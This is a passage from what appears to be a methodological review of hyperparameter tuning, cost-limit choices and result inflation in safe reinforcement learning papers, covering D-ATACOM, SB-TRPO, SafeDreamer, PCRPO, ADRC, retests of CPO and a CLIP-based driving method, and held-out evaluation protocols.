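| D-ATACOM | Learning rate, cost limit and accepted risk, separately on each of three tasks | 10 for tuning, 25 for results; overlap not stated | Tuned on each task, some over fewer settings | 0 to 40, depending on task and method |
| SB-TRPO | One safety setting for all seven tasks | 5; separate test seeds not stated | Library defaults | 0; four baselines also at 15 |
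| SafeDreamer | Cost limit, based on results in vision tasks | 5 for results; tuning seeds not stated | Mostly existing settings, with some changes | 2 in vision tasks |
| PCRPO | Margins around the cost limit, for each task; how chosen not stated | Not stated | Settings tuned by the library's developers | 0.5 to 1,200, depending on task |
| ADRC | Three settings varied on a task that is also in the main results | 5 for main results | Plain and PID multiplier updates | About 25, inferred from the reported averages |

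Where a paper is marked "not stated", the researchers may have used separate test seeds without mentioning it, or may never have tuned the setting.

### Tuning every method on every task

Günster and colleagues give the fullest account of the five. In their three simulated tasks, a cart has to carry an upright pole to a target, a wheeled robot has to cross a room without hitting another robot, and a jointed arm has to score in air hockey. They tried three learning rates for every method on every task, then several cost limits for most methods. For some they also varied the accepted risk, which sets how much of the worst part of the predicted cost a method may ignore, or a setting that dampens the response to cost. The appendix lists every value they tried and marks the ones they chose.

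They made these choices with 10 seeds and reported results on 25. If all 25 were new, luck in the first 10 could not have inflated the reported scores. If the 25 included the original 10, the other 15 had no influence on the choices, so any inflation from luck would shrink to 40 percent of its size. In the earlier example with ten configurations and ten seeds, the inflation would fall from 1.9 points to about 0.8.

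Close fit to a task is a bigger concern. The configuration chosen for D-ATACOM changed with every task:

| Task | Learning rate | Cost limit | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Navigation | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Air hockey | 0.0005 | 1 | 0.9 |

These results show how well D-ATACOM can do when it is tuned on the task at hand, but not how it would do on a fourth task with settings from the first three. Günster and colleagues write that the method needs no excessive tuning because it adjusts its most important hyperparameters itself. But they found it more sensitive to the cost limit than WCSAC, one of the baselines. With a limit of 0.1 or 5 on the cart task, D-ATACOM learned to balance the pole where it started and never moved towards the target.

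The baselines got different amounts of tuning. If the team varied one setting at a time, as the appendix suggests, they tried about eight configurations of D-ATACOM on the cart task, nine of WCSAC and seven of LagSAC, a Lagrangian version of SAC. They tried only three each of PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, another Lagrangian method. Both used a single cost limit per task and a fixed multiplier step size of 0.035, though they trained for twice as many steps. On the cart task, RCPO earned more reward than D-ATACOM but broke the constraints about as badly as an agent that ignored them. A different multiplier step size might have helped, but 0.035 is the only one on the list of values they tried.

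Günster and colleagues point to a similar problem in a comparison of two versions of their method. The main version assumes that future cost follows a normal distribution, and the alternative does not. The main version did slightly better when both used the same hyperparameters. They suspect this was because they had tuned those hyperparameters for the main version, and they leave open whether the alternative could match it.

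The cost limits on the cart task look like the most uneven choice, since D-ATACOM had a limit of 40 and every baseline had 5. The paper compares the violations and returns that the methods actually produced, so a higher limit does not by itself improve a method's results. It would have given D-ATACOM a large advantage if the paper had ranked methods by whether they met their limits. The team said it aimed to find, for each method, the limit with the fewest violations that still allowed reasonable behaviour, which is sensible because the methods respond differently to the same limit.

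Treating the limit as one more hyperparameter means that it no longer defines what counts as safe. That now depends on the authors' judgement of the best trade-off between performance and violations. They give no formula for this trade-off, so another team with the same results could reasonably have chosen a different configuration.

### One safety setting for seven tasks

SB-TRPO has one new hyperparameter, the safety bias $\beta$. Before each policy update, the algorithm estimates the largest cost reduction it could achieve with a small change to the policy. It then requires the update to achieve at least a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction and, within that constraint, tries to raise return. With $\beta = 1$, the idealised version of the method becomes CPO.

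Wagner and colleagues describe a light grid search between 0.6 and 0.9, after which they used 0.75 for all seven of their main Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Because two speed-limit tasks and five navigation tasks share this value, there is much less room to fit it closely to any one task, or to lucky runs on that task, than if each were tuned separately. The search still used benchmark tasks from the main results, so those tasks are not a held-out test of 0.75.

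The team measured safety by the share of episodes without any violation, and return by "safe reward", which counts an episode's return as zero if it includes a violation. They report that changing $\beta$ moves the agent along a nearly straight frontier between safety and safe reward, and conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to $\beta$. This is fair if it means that no value in the range ruins the trade-off, but the share of episodes with violations can still change a lot with a small change in $\beta$. In a version of SB-TRPO that learns to predict future reward and cost, raising $\beta$ from 0.75 to 0.8 on the Car Goal task increased the share of violation-free episodes from 40 to 62 percent and cut safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3.

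In this respect $\beta$ resembles the fixed weights used to penalize side effects. Wagner and colleagues plot the frontier over the whole range of $\beta$, so readers can decide how much harm to accept.

The main results use a version of the method that works with observed totals instead of learned predictions. The paper justifies this choice by speed, since an update took 0.26 seconds instead of 8.12. That reason doesn't depend on the scores, but the choice also affected them. On the Swimmer task, the faster version had a safe reward of 48 at $\beta = 0.75$ and the slower one had 0.67, although both varied a lot between seeds.

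#### Default baselines at a limit of zero

For the ten baselines, Wagner and colleagues used the SafePO library's default settings but changed the cost limit to 0. There are good arguments for both choices. Defaults are easy to reproduce and prevent authors from weakening a rival method with poorly chosen values. The limit of 0 follows from the paper's problem, in which any violation is a catastrophe. Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit confuses the problem specification with an algorithm hyperparameter.

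The default settings are poorly suited to a limit of 0. They are normally used with a limit of 25, and at 0 the multiplier can never fall. Wagner and colleagues point this out and add that performance then becomes highly sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, but they left that value at the default of 0.001 for PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. A poor result for these baselines could come from the method, the limit, or a starting value that nobody had chosen for that limit.

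The team reran four baselines on four tasks with a limit of 15 to see how much the limit mattered. The table gives safe reward, with the share of violation-free episodes in brackets. Arrows show the change when the limit goes from 0 to 15. SB-TRPO has no limit to change.

| Method | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 (99%) | 0.33 (79%) | 1.6 (68%) | 48 (98%) |
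| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 (81%) → 6.8 (44%) | −0.49 (78%) → 0.29 (64%) | 0.09 (79%) → −0.18 (82%) | 1.3 (33%) → 0 (0%) |
| CPO | 0.96 (99%) → 8.3 (54%) | −1.2 (77%) → 0.24 (61%) | −1.3 (86%) → 0.29 (69%) | −3.8 (99%) → 0 (0%) |
| RCPO | 10 (90%) → 9.4 (61%) | −0.48 (84%) → 0.43 (60%) | −0.01 (85%) → 1.0 (71%) | 7.0 (67%) → 0 (0%) |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 (97%) → 11 (69%) | −1.4 (83%) → 0.48 (58%) | −2.2 (88%) → 1.2 (66%) | −18 (97%) → 0.05 (1%) |

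Wagner and colleagues conclude that the looser limit makes the baselines much less safe without a matching gain in reward. This is clearly true for Swimmer, where almost every episode under the looser limit included a violation. The results for Car Circle are mixed, because CPO and C-TRPO became much less safe but also gained a lot of safe reward.

On Point Goal, by contrast, the results suggest that most of SB-TRPO's lead over C-TRPO, a relative of CPO, depended on the limit. The lead is 3.8 points of safe reward at a limit of 0 but only 0.4 points at 15, where the two agents complete almost the same share of episodes without a violation. With five seeds and a standard deviation of about 0.5 for each method, the standard error of the 0.4-point difference is about 0.3, so the remaining lead could easily be chance.

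SB-TRPO's own cost helps explain this. It averaged 18 on Point Goal, which exceeds limits of both 0 and 15. With a limit of 0, C-TRPO reduced its cost to 8.7 but lost nearly all useful behaviour. The fairest comparison would give each baseline a limit that brings its cost to about 18, and the run with a limit of 15 comes closer to that than the run with a limit of 0.

A smaller difference is in the ordinary hyperparameters. Wagner and colleagues took most of these from TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, but SB-TRPO uses 50 iterations to compute each update, while those methods use 15. More iterations usually make the update more accurate. The difference may matter very little, and anyone could check by running CPO with 50 iterations.

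### Limits that depend on the method or the task

SafeDreamer used a cost limit of 2, much stricter than the customary 25, for tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. The aim was an agent with almost no unsafe events. Huang and colleagues report that they chose 2 through experiments, because all versions of SafeDreamer converged to nearly zero cost at that limit.

SafeDreamer also explains why it did not use a cost limit of 0. The method imagines possible sequences of actions and rejects those whose predicted cost is over the limit. The predictions are slightly wrong, so even a safe plan may have a small positive predicted cost. With a limit of 0, the planner could reject every plan and become too cautious to learn. One version of the method, which uses its model to train a policy in advance instead of planning at every step, worked with a limit of 0 on some tasks but needed more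 data.

Choosing a limit because the new method works well with it is the clearest way to make a comparison favour that method. The concern is smaller here because Huang and colleagues applied the same limit of 2 to the baselines they list for the vision tasks, and said so. A limit of 2 is also closer than 25 to the stated goal of zero cost. They also report average cost, so readers don't have to accept 2 as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

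The baselines came with settings made for a cost limit of 25. At a limit of 2, a multiplier that overshoots early in training takes much longer to come down. One baseline, LAMBDA, learns a model from images, as SafeDreamer does. Huang and colleagues ran it with its official code, changing its planning length to match their own and its cost limit from 25 to 2. LAMBDA earned about as much reward as one version of SafeDreamer, but that version's cost was 94.3 percent lower. Tuning LAMBDA for the stricter limit might remove some of this difference.

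They did make other changes that probably helped the baselines. They enlarged the networks of the methods without a learned model from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512, to match the capacity of the model-based ones. For Safe SLAC, another image-based method, they doubled the number of steps the agent repeats each action, because this had helped both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer. They also found a better discount factor for two baselines that track the remaining safety budget. These changes go beyond running the default code, but they don't amount to equal tuning.

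In tasks where the agent receives numerical readings instead of images, SafeDreamer had a cost limit of 0, while the settings listed for the baselines have a limit of 2. This mismatch favours SafeDreamer on cost, since the baselines only had to keep cost at or below 2, but puts it at a disadvantage on return, which a stricter limit usually lowers. Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer did better on both, and the mismatch cannot account for the higher return.

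For other safety tasks, they suggest that users tune the multiplier's starting value and all three gains of the PID update at various scales. The published settings may therefore fit the benchmark too closely to carry over to other tasks, even though one set worked for nearly all of the paper's own tasks.

#### Different limits for similar tasks

Gu and colleagues used a different cost limit for almost every task. Some variation is unavoidable because cost measures different things in different tasks. In one task, a humanoid robot has to stand up, and the cost reflects effort and contact forces, so a limit of 1,200 there can't be compared with a limit of 25 in a task where cost counts unsafe steps.

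That does not explain the cost limits in the three speed-limit tasks. Each step above a set speed costs 1 in all three, but the cost limit is 0.5 for the Ant robot, 3.5 for Swimmer and 25 for Hopper. The paper gives no reason for these values. There could be a good one, because an agent may break one speed limit far more often than another, and the frontiers in the 2025 multiplier study suggest that a useful cost limit varies by task. But readers cannot tell whether the limits were chosen before or after PCRPO's results were known. A second Swimmer experiment uses a cost limit of 0.08, so the paper at least shows how PCRPO behaves at two limits on that task.

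PCRPO also has an upper and a lower margin around the cost limit. The agent works only on reducing cost when its cost is above the upper margin, only on increasing return when its cost is below the lower margin, and on both in between. On Hopper, the upper margin is 0 and the lower margin is 9, so the agent works on both when its cost is between 16 and 25. On Ant, both margins are 0.25. On Swimmer, the lower margin is infinite, so the agent never ignores cost. The baselines have no equivalent setting that changes with the task.

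For the main comparison, Gu and colleagues took the baselines' hyperparameters from OmniSafe. They noted that the library's developers had already fine-tuned these values, and suggested that the baselines may perform best with them. This is more plausible for Hopper at the customary limit of 25 than for Ant at 0.5, because a multiplier setting that works well at one limit can work poorly at another.

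They then repeated the comparison with "identical hyperparameters", giving every baseline a learning rate of 0.001 and keeping it constant during training. PCRPO and one of the baselines, PCPO, already used 0.001, but the other two baselines, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian, normally use 0.0003 and performed badly after the change. Identical values tend to favour whichever method they came from, even though they can look like the fairest design. An equal search for each method avoids this, and may give the methods different learning rates.

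### What disclosure can reveal

In the ADRC paper, Zhang and colleagues tested their method with four learning algorithms on 12 combinations of robot and task, using five seeds. They also varied three of the method's settings on one of those tasks, RacecarGoal, and published the results. One controls how quickly the cost target falls from the agent's initial level to the limit, and the other two control how strongly the multiplier responds to cost. Their main measure is the violation rate, the share of training episodes in which cost exceeds the limit.

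For PPO on RacecarGoal, the main results and the sweeps give different violation rates:

| Multiplier update | Sweeps | Main results, five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84% | 81% ± 19 |
| PID | 79% | 72% ± 25 |
| ADRC | 33% | 47% ± 22 |

ADRC's lead over the PID update is 46 points in the sweeps and 25 points in the main results. If the settings were the same, chance could explain the difference. With a standard deviation of 22 points across seeds, a single run with a violation rate of 33 percent would not be unusual. But a reader who saw only the sweeps would think ADRC's lead was almost twice as large as the five-seed results suggest.

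The sweeps also contain evidence against strong selection. With one of the response settings at 0.1, the rate was 33 percent, the same as for the complete method in a separate experiment. At 0.01 it was only 20 percent. The matching figures suggest that the main results used 0.1. If so, Zhang and colleagues passed over a value that looked considerably better on this task.

The claim that all tested values significantly outperform the existing methods is too strong. At a value of 1, the violation rate was 70 percent, compared with 79 percent for the PID update. Given the spread between seeds, this nine-point difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

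Return figures help readers interpret the violation rate. On Hopper with TRPO, the violation rate was 1 percent with ADRC and 39 percent with the PID update. ADRC also had an average cost of 12, compared with 24 for PID, and its return was about a quarter lower, at 1,081 compared with 1,448. An agent whose average cost is just under the limit will exceed it in many more episodes than one that aims well below it. Part of ADRC's advantage on this task could therefore come from acting as if the limit were stricter. Running the PID update with a lower limit would test that.

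Detailed tables can also expose errors unrelated to tuning. In the ADRC paper's summary table, the CarPush figures for three of the four learning algorithms match those that the appendix lists under CarGoal. For two of these three, the appendix also swaps the labels of the plain and PID updates. This looks like a mix-up in preparing the tables. ADRC has the lowest violation rate on CarPush in both tables, but its lead over the better of the plain and PID updates differs. With the TD3 algorithm, the lead is 30 points in the summary and 7 in the appendix, compared with 16 and 5 for TRPO and 5 and 6 for DDPG.

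### Why disclosure cannot measure inflation

Inflation is the difference between a reported result and the result the same configuration would get on new runs or new tasks. A paper's description of its tuning gives at most the reported result, so it isn't enough to calculate inflation. Two papers could describe the same search and still have very different inflation, because inflation also depends on how close in quality the configurations were.

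For lucky seeds, a good description does allow a rough upper bound. Eight equally good configurations with 10 seeds each, about the size of D-ATACOM's search on the cart task, would give the winner an average excess of 0.45 standard deviations between seeds:

$$m(8)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{10}} \approx \frac{1.42\,s}{3.16} \approx 0.45\,s.$$

The excess would be at most about $0.18\,s$ if the 25 reported runs included the 10 used for tuning, and zero if they did not. This assumes normal noise and a choice based on a single score, whereas Günster and colleagues weighed return against safety. Even so, the figure is small enough that lucky seeds are unlikely to explain any large advantage in that paper. The same calculation is impossible for SB-TRPO because Wagner and colleagues give the range of their grid search but not the number of values in it.

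The other effects have no such bound. Measuring how closely D-ATACOM's settings fit its three tasks would require testing it on other tasks. Measuring how much SafeDreamer gained from LAMBDA's settings would require tuning LAMBDA for a limit of 2 and comparing the two again. The papers disclose enough to identify these experiments, but nobody has run them.

Published papers may also leave out much of the search. Researchers usually try many settings while developing a method, long before the formal sweep reported in an appendix. They keep ideas that work on the benchmark and drop those that fail, and may not remember how many they tried. Dozens of informal experiments on the same tasks can shape the design of a method with only one tuned hyperparameter.

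Ranking papers by the number of questionable choices they disclose would therefore be a mistake. Readers know about the limits of 40 and 5 on the cart task because Günster and colleagues printed them side by side. If they had published only their learning curves, the paper would have looked fairer, but the comparison would have been just as uneven.

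## Safety gains that were tested again

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) lost its reported advantage over Lagrangian methods when one of its inventors helped test it on new tasks. A 2026 driving method lost most of its reported gains when its own authors re-examined it within three months.

### Constrained Policy Optimization on new tasks

CPO calculates its penalty on cost from scratch at every update, rather than adjusting a multiplier gradually, so that the new policy should stay within the limit. This ought to help most early in training, before a multiplier has had time to rise. Joshua Achiam and colleagues, who introduced CPO in 2017, claimed that it controlled cost better than a Lagrangian baseline. According to Ray and colleagues, Achiam's team compared the methods' cost curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit.

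Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the opposite on Safety Gym and called the result surprising. CPO exceeded the limit by far more than PPO-Lagrangian did. TRPO-Lagrangian is a closer comparison because CPO also builds on TRPO. TRPO-Lagrangian's excess cost was under 2 percent of PPO's, while CPO's was 59 percent. CPO also did worse over training as a whole, where it was supposed to be strongest. Its average cost per training step was 65 percent of PPO's, compared with about a quarter for each Lagrangian method.

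Better tuning of the Lagrangian baselines could explain the reversal, since Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand. But the tasks also changed, and Safety Gym's benchmark leaves out the circle task that resembles those in the 2017 paper. CPO has to predict how each update will affect cost, and its predictions may be worse in cluttered rooms with changing layouts. The code and the measure were also new, and an average over training can hide the spikes that the 2017 comparison focused on. Unfamiliarity with CPO probably doesn't explain the reversal, because Achiam worked on both papers. Running the 2019 code on the 2017 tasks would help separate the other explanations.

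### One driving method in two papers

In many driving simulators, the cost signal appears only once the car has hit something, so the learning algorithm gets no warning. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, tried to provide a warning using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, compares images of the scene with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Images that match descriptions of good driving earn a reward bonus scaled by a confidence score. Images that match descriptions of danger feed into PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier update, which should raise the penalty before collisions accumulate.

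The main test in the paper, which appeared in June, was the hardest level of FormulaOne, where a race car has to reach seven goals in turn on a track with 200 barriers. With a cost limit of 25, VLM-Safe-RL had a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5 over five seeds. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.7 and a cost of 55.8 over three seeds. Tetteh and Fleming concluded that only their method combined a substantial return with a cost below the limit. They also reported fewer catastrophes (episodes with a cost above 100) in medium traffic on the MetaDrive simulator.

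In September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) drew much weaker conclusions about the same method in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. The FormulaOne test results in the two papers match seed by seed, so they evidently come from the same trained policies. Tetteh and Fleming trained new policies for MetaDrive.

### A return made up of bonuses

The return of 31.8 included the CLIP bonus. The effect is easiest to see in a version of the method without the confidence score. CLIP's average score for good driving was about 0.635, the bonus weight was 0.1 and an episode lasted 1,000 steps, so the bonus came to

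$$0.1 \times 0.635 \times 1000 = 63.5.$$

This version's recorded return was 63.8, which leaves about 0.3 for driving. PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.7 from driving alone.

When Tetteh and Fleming tested the main version without the bonus, its return was 0.06, compared with 10 for reaching a single goal. In 1,000 test episodes with 20 policies from six methods, no car reached a goal.

The June paper already contained a sign of this. Tetteh and Fleming attributed the low cost of one PPO-Lagrangian baseline to its lack of progress, but in the same tests their own method had an even lower average return (0.07, compared with 0.10 for the baseline).

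The danger signal had almost no effect on the multiplier either. The update multiplies the signal's distance from 0.5 by a weight of 0.01. With an average signal of 0.624, the contribution is

$$0.01 \times (0.624 - 0.5) = 0.00124.$$

The update adds the danger term to the gap between cost and the limit, and that gap was typically about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the multiplier from the training records without the danger term, it changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

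They also checked whether CLIP's scores rise before a collision, which they had illustrated in June with a single episode. In September they used 360 episodes to calculate how often a score was higher on a step shortly before a collision than on another step. All 96 results, for different signals and time spans, were below the 50 percent expected by chance.

This also casts doubt on the June paper's sensitivity test. Tetteh and Fleming had varied the weight of the danger term on the hardest FormulaOne level, using one seed per value. They found stable results between 0.005 and 0.02, with the best value near their default of 0.01. A term this small could hardly have affected the results across that range, so the apparent optimum was probably noise.

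### A baseline with matching settings

In June, Tetteh and Fleming wrote that all their algorithms shared the same optimisation settings. The September paper lists a difference. After each round of data collection, VLM-Safe-RL made 40 update passes and the main PPO-Lagrangian baseline made only 10. Their multipliers also started at different values. Two other PPO-Lagrangian runs did match VLM-Safe-RL on both settings, and using them as the baseline reverses the result:

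| Method | Runs | Catastrophes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-Safe-RL | 5 | 8.0% | 22 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, original settings | 3 | 18.3% | 109 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, matched settings | 2 | 2.5% | 11 |
| PPO with PID update | 3 | 8.3% | 23 |

The catastrophe rates come from 20 test episodes per run and the average costs from 50.

The matched baseline's 2.5 percent is one catastrophe in 40 episodes, which is far too little evidence to show that VLM-Safe-RL is worse. The matched baseline's two runs also used different seeds from the three runs with the original settings, so the settings may not explain the whole difference between the baselines. Which method had the lower cost during training depended on the period measured. The matched baseline's cost was 20.9 in the final round but averaged 41.4 over the last ten rounds, while VLM-Safe-RL's was about 22.5 in both cases.

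The PID update is a better test, because it had three runs and also made 40 update passes. It used no information from CLIP and did about as well as VLM-Safe-RL on both measures.

The choice of baseline also affects the older dispute about CPO. In the same FormulaOne tests, CPO's average cost was 50, which makes it look safer than PPO-Lagrangian with the original settings but less safe than PPO-Lagrangian with the matched ones.

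### New runs in traffic

On MetaDrive, the pattern of results changed completely between the two papers. The table gives catastrophe rates for PPO-Lagrangian followed by VLM-Safe-RL.

| Traffic level | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |

The June gain on Medium disappeared because the baseline improved. VLM-Safe-RL's rates on Easy and Medium changed by only two or three points, while the baseline's fell by about 15 points. On Hard, the baseline hardly changed and VLM-Safe-RL improved.

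To explain the June pattern, Tetteh and Fleming had suggested that CLIP could detect merging cars several moments ahead in medium traffic, but that other vehicles came into view too late on the hard maps. The September results fit neither explanation.

The June gain was also less certain than it appeared. Tetteh and Fleming gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 26 points for the reduction on Medium, which they calculated by resampling individual episodes. But each method's 100 episodes came from only five policies, and the baseline policies' catastrophe rates ranged from 15 to 60 percent. If each policy counts as one observation, the 15-point reduction has a standard error of about 10 points.

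In September they resampled training runs instead, using ten per method on Hard. The interval for the reduction on Hard was 3 to 22 points, and VLM-Safe-RL had the lower rate on nine of the ten seeds. On Easy, it did worse on all three seeds.

Tetteh and Fleming also repeated their experiment by accident. They trained another five policies per level to test a different confidence setting, but the change never took effect, so the configuration was the same as before. The repeats had catastrophe rates of 25.2 percent on Easy, 21.2 percent on Medium and 27.6 percent on Hard, which differ from the first set by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points. If Tetteh and Fleming had reported only the repeats, the reduction on Hard would have been 4 points instead of 12.

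They also trained policies with two other sets of descriptions for CLIP. Across all 35 VLM-Safe-RL runs on Hard, the average catastrophe rate is 21.7 percent, about 10 points below the baseline. Across all 14 runs on Easy, it is 26.6 percent, almost twice the baseline's rate. The gain on Hard and the loss on Easy therefore both persist with more runs. However, these comparisons all use the same ten baseline runs on Hard and three on Easy, so an unusually good or bad set of baseline runs would distort all of them in the same direction.

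All of these tests used roads from the training set. MetaDrive divides the evaluation seed by the number of training scenarios and uses the remainder to choose a scenario. With 100 training scenarios, seeds 10,000 to 10,019 select scenarios 0 to 19. In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported fixing this by increasing the number of training scenarios to 10,000, but the same seeds still gave remainders of 0 to 19. In September, they acknowledged that all their MetaDrive results come from the training pool. Both methods trained on that pool, so the overlap does not obviously favour either, but the results don't show how well either performs on unfamiliar roads.

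### Low cost from doing less

A car that never moves can satisfy almost any cost limit. Ray and colleagues' ranking rule would place it above a car that finishes the course with a cost of 26 when the limit is 25. Evaluations therefore need to report a measure of task progress, such as goals reached or distance covered, alongside average cost.

In FormulaOne, the methods that moved furthest generally had the highest costs. Tetteh and Fleming measured an average path of 5.7 distance units for ordinary PPO, with a cost of 342. VLM-Safe-RL covered 2.3 units with a cost of 16. Distance does not explain every difference, since CPO covered slightly less ground than VLM-Safe-RL, at 2.2 units, but had a higher cost of 39. But when no car reaches even the first goal, a lower cost is weak evidence of how safely the method would drive a whole lap.

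Inactivity may also explain part of the gain on MetaDrive Hard. In 28.6 percent of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes, compared with 5.2 percent of the baseline's, the car had no cost and a return below 20, which suggests that it barely drove. Without those episodes, the catastrophe rates would be about 27 percent for VLM-Safe-RL and 33 percent for the baseline, and the difference between them would be roughly half the original. This correction is rough because some of the excluded episodes may show careful driving.

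VLM-Safe-RL's average return on Hard was −468, compared with −653 for the baseline. This does not show that it drove better, because a parked car would have a return near zero, higher than either.

### A gain that recurred

The PID update has held up better when tested again. Stooke and colleagues reported in 2020 that it reduced violations during training, and tests on the CRAX benchmark reproduced this result in 2026 with new tasks and new code. In FormulaOne, the PID update's cost averaged 22.3 over the last ten rounds of training, compared with 41.4 for the plain update with the same number of update passes and the same starting multiplier.

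This supports a narrow claim about steadier cost during training. In the FormulaOne tests after training, the PID update had a higher average cost (23) than the matched plain update (11), although the plain update had only two runs.

### Why leakage is hard to isolate

Neither retest simply reran the chosen configuration and its baseline on new seeds with the same evaluation. The CPO comparison changed the tasks, the code and the measure of safety. Between June and September, Tetteh and Fleming trained new MetaDrive policies, ran more test episodes, fixed the traffic and restarted the simulator before every episode. Any of these changes could have affected the results.

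Some of the problems they found are unrelated to selection. Counting the bonus as return would mislead readers regardless of the number of seeds. The difference in update passes made the comparison unfair, but neither paper indicates whether it came from tuning VLM-Safe-RL more carefully or from an oversight.

The accidental repeats on MetaDrive come closest to a proper test, because they used the same configuration and evaluation. If selection had inflated the first results, the repeats should generally have been worse. They were worse on Hard but better on Easy and Medium, which looks more like ordinary variation between runs.

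## Keeping tuning separate from testing: seeds, task families and cost limits

The retests of CPO and VLM-Safe-RL could not isolate the effect of tuning. Authors can run a cleaner test before they publish by fixing the cost limits in advance and testing on seeds and tasks they never used for tuning.

### New seeds for the final result

Eimer and colleagues recommend a procedure that any reinforcement learning paper could follow:

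1. Divide the environment variations and random seeds into a training set and a test set.
2. List the hyperparameters to tune, with a range for each.
3. Choose a tuning method, such as random search.
4. Fix its budget.
5. Choose the measure that the search will optimise.
6. Run the search on the training set with several tuning seeds.
7. Run the winning configuration on the test set with separate test seeds, and report those results.

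The baselines go through the same steps with the same budget. Eimer and colleagues advise using at least five tuning seeds. In their larger experiments, a budget of 16 runs means 80 training runs if each budgeted run covers all five tuning seeds, and the test adds 10. Repeating this three times brings the total to 270 for each method and task, or 990 with the budget of 64.

Step 5 needs more care in a safety paper because the search has to weigh return against cost. In the earlier example with five safe and five unsafe configurations, picking the one with the highest return among those whose measured cost met the limit gave an unsafe configuration 60 percent of the time with three seeds. If the researchers accepted only configurations with a measured cost at least one standard error below the limit, this would fall to 12 percent, and at least one safe configuration would still pass 96 percent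 of the time.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar two-stage approach: a sweep picks a configuration, then new runs measure it. With ten configurations, ten runs of each in the sweep and 100 new runs of the winner, this takes 200 runs. The score from the new runs is an unbiased estimate for the chosen configuration. It probably understates the best configuration's performance, since the sweep may have picked a slightly worse one, and a narrow interval around the score does not reflect that uncertainty. This drawback matters less for safety, where users mainly need to know the cost of the configuration they will run.

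Researchers could measure the uncertainty in choosing a configuration by repeating the whole sweep with new seeds, but 100 repetitions with the same ten configurations and ten seeds each would take 10,000 runs. The guide proposes a bootstrapped version that uses only the 100 runs of a single sweep. Researchers draw ten runs with replacement from each configuration's ten, average them for each configuration, and record the highest average across configurations. They repeat this many times and report the mean and spread of the recorded values.

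The spread of the bootstrapped results is informative, but their mean is still biased upward by picking a winner. Resampling adds noise to already noisy averages, and taking the maximum favours configurations that either source of noise has raised. If all ten configurations have a true return of 10 and a spread of 4 across seeds, the best average in the sweep will be about 11.9 and the bootstrapped mean about 12.7. Researchers could avoid this bias by picking each winner from the resampled runs and scoring it on the runs left out of that resample, typically three or four of the ten.

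### New environments from a known distribution

New seeds cannot protect against environment overfitting because they leave the task unchanged. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011), in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, use this term for cases where designers adapt a learning algorithm so closely to the test environment that it does badly in others it was meant for. In the extreme case, a program that already contains the best policy for a benchmark would beat every program that has to learn one. Real cases are usually unintentional and much milder, but simulators make them likely because designers can experiment until they know the test environment thoroughly.

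Whiteson and colleagues propose testing on many environments that the evaluator samples from a distribution. For example, each trial in a helicopter task has a different wind speed. In the open version of their protocol, designers know the distribution and can practise on as many samples as they like, but the test uses new samples. In the secret version, designers see only a fixed set of tuning environments. The secret version gives more protection when the distribution is a guess about real conditions. But it needs a trusted third party to keep the distribution secret, so Whiteson and colleagues consider it practical mainly for competitions.

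They demonstrated the open version with an agent that works out the range of its sensor readings as it learns. They compared it with an agent that used one wide range everywhere and another that knew the correct range in advance. For each type of agent, they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 tuning environments, or 75,600 trials, and ran the best configuration on 100 new environments. They repeated this for variations of three standard tasks. The adaptive agent did significantly better than the wide-range agent on all three, and about as well as the one that knew the range.

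Whiteson and colleagues designed these environments to favour adaptation, so the results are weak evidence about the agent itself. They do illustrate how a benchmark with a single environment can hide the benefit of a useful feature, because designers could look up the correct range for that environment and adapting to it would have no advantage.

An adaptive Lagrange multiplier is useful because the right penalty differs from task to task, but a benchmark that lets researchers tune a fixed penalty for each task removes much of that benefit. Safety Gym varies the room layout within each task but keeps the reward scale and number of hazards fixed. A distribution of tasks that varied both would test whether a multiplier rule can cope with unfamiliar conditions. No safe reinforcement learning study appears to have used one for this purpose.

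### Tuning games and test games

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a benchmark that divided tasks more simply, with five Atari games for tuning and 50 for testing. The team drew the test games at random from 123 that met basic requirements, such as having a single-player mode.

One method, DISCO, did reasonably well on the tuning games and much worse on the others. It scored 755 on Asterix, a tuning game, where a simple method called Basic scored 862. On Zaxxon, a test game, DISCO scored 70 and Basic scored 1,392. Scores on individual games varied a lot for every method, but DISCO was also the weakest learner across the whole benchmark. It would have looked more competitive on the five tuning games alone.

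Later researchers often ignored the split. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), some tuned on the entire suite and others tuned separately for each game. The paper recommends returning to the split, because a fixed set of about 60 games creates a risk of overfitting and testing on entirely new problems is impractical. *Atari-5* (2022) uses three games for tuning and five for evaluation, and needs a tenth as many evaluations as the full suite.

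The choice of tuning tasks remains a weakness. In the simulations with six small control tasks, tuning on two arbitrary tasks often led to a wrong ranking. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers know little about how to choose tuning environments that represent later use.

### AlgoPerf's held-out workloads

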